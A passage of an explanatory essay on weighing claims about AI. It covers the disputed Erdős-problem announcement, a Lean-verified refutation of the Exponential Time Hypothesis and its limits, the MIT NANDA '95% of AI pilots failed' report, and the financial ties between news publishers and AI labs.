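Weil probably read "open" the way most people would and was too pleased to check. A deliberate lie seems unlikely, because Bloom was bound to see the post and could refute it by pointing to the papers. Working for OpenAI may still have influenced Weil, since people check good news about their own company less carefully than bad news. Hassabis and LeCun, who also mocked the claim, worked for OpenAI's competitors and had good reason to enjoy its embarrassment, but their criticism was right.

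The search itself was useful. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) explains that problem 339 came from a 100-page paper with roughly 700 citations, any of which might have contained the answer. Mathematicians normally follow chains of references or guess the right search phrase, but with GPT-5 they could paste in the problem. Bloom called this ability "useful and impressive enough" without the embellishment.

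OpenAI's models soon did produce original mathematics. In May 2026, one of them disproved a conjecture that most experts had believed. This time Bloom was among the mathematicians who explained the work, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*. He still stressed the human role in digesting and improving the proof. Bubeck was modest again, saying that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new".

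### A proof that anyone can check

On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, a standard problem in computer science. A 3-SAT problem has n true-or-false variables and a list of conditions. Each condition names three variables and holds if at least one of them has the required value. The task is to find out whether all the conditions can hold at once.

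The obvious method is to try every combination. With 100 variables there are 2¹⁰⁰ of them, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰. Earlier algorithms were much faster than this, but their running time still grew as 2 to the power of a fixed fraction of n, the number of variables. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed that every algorithm needs at least 2ᶜⁿ steps, for some constant c above zero. OpenAI's algorithm needs about 2 to the power of n × (log log n)/√(log n), leaving out a constant. The fraction multiplying n shrinks towards zero as n grows, so for any fixed c above zero, the algorithm eventually takes fewer than 2ᶜⁿ steps.

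OpenAI published a version of the proof in Lean, a language for writing mathematics so precisely that a small program can check that every step follows from the axioms or from earlier steps. This makes the proof a verifiable disclosure in the strictest sense, whatever OpenAI stood to gain from it.

A person still has to check that the formal statement matches the claim in the English announcement. If someone defined "one step" so loosely that trying a billion combinations counted as one, Lean would accept a correct proof of a worthless theorem. Szeider made this check in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* the day after the announcement, and found that the Lean statement expressed the intended result, with a slightly weaker bound on running time than the paper's.

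Others soon reached the same conclusion with their own proofs. Two days after the announcement, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow reported in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had already written simpler proofs. Anthropic had also posted its own, in *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), which an internal Claude model had discovered and which also came with a Lean version. A month later, *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) reported an even simpler one. Anthropic's agreement is especially convincing because it competes with OpenAI.

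Readers had to trust Weil's description of the work on the Erdős problems until Bloom corrected it. They didn't need OpenAI's description of the ETH work, because they could rely on outsiders who can read Lean.

### What a proof leaves out

OpenAI's algorithm won't make computers much faster at solving hard scheduling or design problems, though the announcement could easily give that impression. Szeider calculated how large a problem must be before the algorithm does more than search through every combination, a figure missing from OpenAI's paper. Even for the faster of the algorithm's two versions, the problem must have at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. That number has 39,457 digits, while the number of atoms in the observable universe has about 81, so the algorithm is useless on any problem that fits in a computer.

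In *Another Step Towards Optiland*, Fortnow (2026) predicted that no version of it would beat the method that practical solvers already use. It also offers nothing new for the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities. The result matters because researchers had used ETH to argue that many other problems are hard. Those arguments no longer hold, though their conclusions may still be true.

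A proof also doesn't reveal how many other problems the model failed to solve. On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that settled 372 major open problems. Fortnow (2026), in *Open No More*, wrote that nobody in the field would forget the day, but noted that the AI had solved under 10% of the problems it was given. That means it attempted more than 3,700. If it had attempted only 400, the proofs would be just as correct, but a mathematician with a new problem could expect it to succeed about nine times out of ten instead of less than once.

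Cost is another gap. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof took about 10,000 agents 88 hours, or 880,000 agent-hours, equivalent to one agent working continuously for a century. At a hypothetical price of $5 per agent-hour, that would cost $4.4 million. Readers can't tell from the proof itself how much work it took.

Mathematics also suits AI unusually well, because a program such as Lean can reject wrong answers automatically. A model can fail a thousand times and output only the attempt that passed. Accounting software has nothing comparable to check whether it has put an expense in the right category. Success at open problems is therefore strong evidence of ability in mathematics but weaker evidence that a model could run an office. Epoch found in November that no leading model met its standard for employees on any task, which is compatible with the proofs.

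Scientific American reported that Buckmaster alleged OpenAI took up the Navier–Stokes problem after learning that he and Alpöge were using a particular method on a related problem. OpenAI denied this. Checking the proof in Lean "all but guarantees" that it is correct, but doesn't show who deserves credit for the idea.

People can check a proof without understanding it. The website that hosts Anthropic's ETH paper labels each submission, and this paper's label lists the level of human understanding as "some parts". OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes such manuscripts as "raw research data". OpenAI asked outside experts to organise groups to study them, and Impagliazzo and Paturi agreed to work on the proof that had overturned their hypothesis.

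### The report that 95% of AI pilots failed

News coverage can exaggerate AI's failures as readily as its successes. In July 2025, *The GenAI Divide*, from the MIT Media Lab's NANDA project, reported that 95% of organisations were getting "zero return" from generative AI, despite spending $30 billion to $40 billion on it. The report became one of the most quoted pieces of evidence that AI was a bubble.

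The finding changed depending on where people read it:

| Where | What happened to the 5% | What happened to the rest |
|---|---|---|
| The report's summary | Organisations that got some return | "Zero return" |
| A passage quoted in Virtualization Review's *MIT Report Finds Most AI Business Investments Fail, Reveals 'GenAI Divide'* (2025) | Pilots "extracting millions in value" | "No measurable P&L impact" |
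| Estrada (2025), in an early news story | Pilots with rapid revenue growth | "Little to no measurable impact" |
| A Fortune headline three days later | Pilots that did not fail | Failed |

Saying that 95% of companies saw no measurable effect on profit is different from saying that 95% got no return. Suppose 100 companies each run a pilot. Five make millions, 40 save a little staff time that nobody measures, and 55 get nothing. Then 95% saw no measurable effect on profit, but only 55% got no return. The shift from the first claim to the second began in the report, so it is partly responsible for the headlines, as Apple's researchers are for the headlines about their work.

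The evidence was also thinner than a figure like 95% suggests. The project conducted 52 interviews, surveyed 153 business leaders and reviewed more than 300 publicly announced uses of AI, according to a summary of MIT NANDA's report. Estrada's story instead reported 150 interviews and 350 people surveyed. If the 5% came from the 52 interviews alone, it would represent about three companies, and the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 16%.

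A bigger problem is that the 95% figure includes companies that never ran a pilot. For AI tools built for a specific business task, the report found that 60% of organisations had evaluated one, 20% had reached a pilot and 5% had put one into regular use. On those figures, a quarter of the organisations that ran a pilot succeeded. The failure rate among them was therefore 75%, which is still poor.

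NANDA (Networked Agents and Decentralized Architecture), the project behind the report, promotes systems in which AI agents work together. The report attributed the failures to tools that didn't learn from their users or fit into a company's work, rather than to the quality of the models. That diagnosis may be correct, but it also favours the sort of technology the project develops, so anyone who sold AI shares because of the report was reacting to a case for more AI.

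Some investors apparently did sell. On 19 August, the day after Estrada's story, Nvidia's shares fell by about 3.5% and Palantir's by about 9%. In Fortune's (2025) view, traders had read only the headlines and taken the report as an indictment of AI as a whole. But Altman had said a few days earlier that investors were overexcited about AI, so the fall can't be attributed to the report alone.

### What publishers gain and lose

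The publishers reporting these claims have financial ties to the labs. Language models are trained on news articles, and many publishers have sold OpenAI the right to use theirs. The Financial Times signed a deal in April 2024. News Corp, which owns The Wall Street Journal, signed one in May, reportedly worth $250 million or more over five years. Condé Nast, which owns WIRED, signed in August. In January 2025, Axios agreed to a partnership in which OpenAI paid for new local newsrooms.

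News Corp's licensing deal is worth about $50 million a year, only half a percent of its revenue at the time. But nearly all of that money is profit, because licensing existing articles costs almost nothing, so executives negotiating a renewal might prefer not to annoy the customer.

Other publishers have reasons to want the labs to lose. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, alleging that they had used its articles without permission. Ziff Davis, which owns PCMag and CNET, sued OpenAI in April 2025. A publisher suing a lab gains if the public thinks the lab stole its work, and also if people believe that models trained on its articles are enormously valuable, since that could raise the damages. The Times has since licensed its work to Amazon, a major investor in another lab, Anthropic.

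Labs can also own the media that cover them. OpenAI has reportedly bought TBPN, a live talk show on which technology executives discuss the day's news. Ownership could affect the show's coverage even if OpenAI gave no orders. A host could skip an awkward question about the company, and a rival's chief executive may be less candid on a competitor's programme.

Grants create a different pressure. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism pays for reporters to work in newsrooms, with money from donors who worry about catastrophic risks from AI. This funding could make stories about these risks more common by paying people to look for them, even if no donor sees a draft. It also supports slow investigations that a newsroom that depends on web traffic might not attempt.

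These ties don't reliably produce friendly or hostile coverage. Axios reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was $20 billion lower than people had thought, and the Financial Times saw the documents. WIRED published allegations that OpenAI was discouraging unwelcome economic research. All three had taken OpenAI's money, directly or through their owners. The New York Times, which has sued OpenAI, gave its story about ETH a headline that was very favourable to the company, "How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science".

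These examples rule out only the crudest form of influence, because published stories don't show which ones editors dropped. A better test would compare coverage before and after the deals, both at newspapers that signed and at those that didn't. Suppose 40% of articles about OpenAI were critical in both groups before the deals, and the share then fell to 30% at newspapers that signed and 38% at those that didn't. The deals would be the most likely cause of the extra eight-point drop. Comparing the two groups only after the deals would provide much weaker evidence, because publishers that already liked OpenAI might have been quicker to sign.
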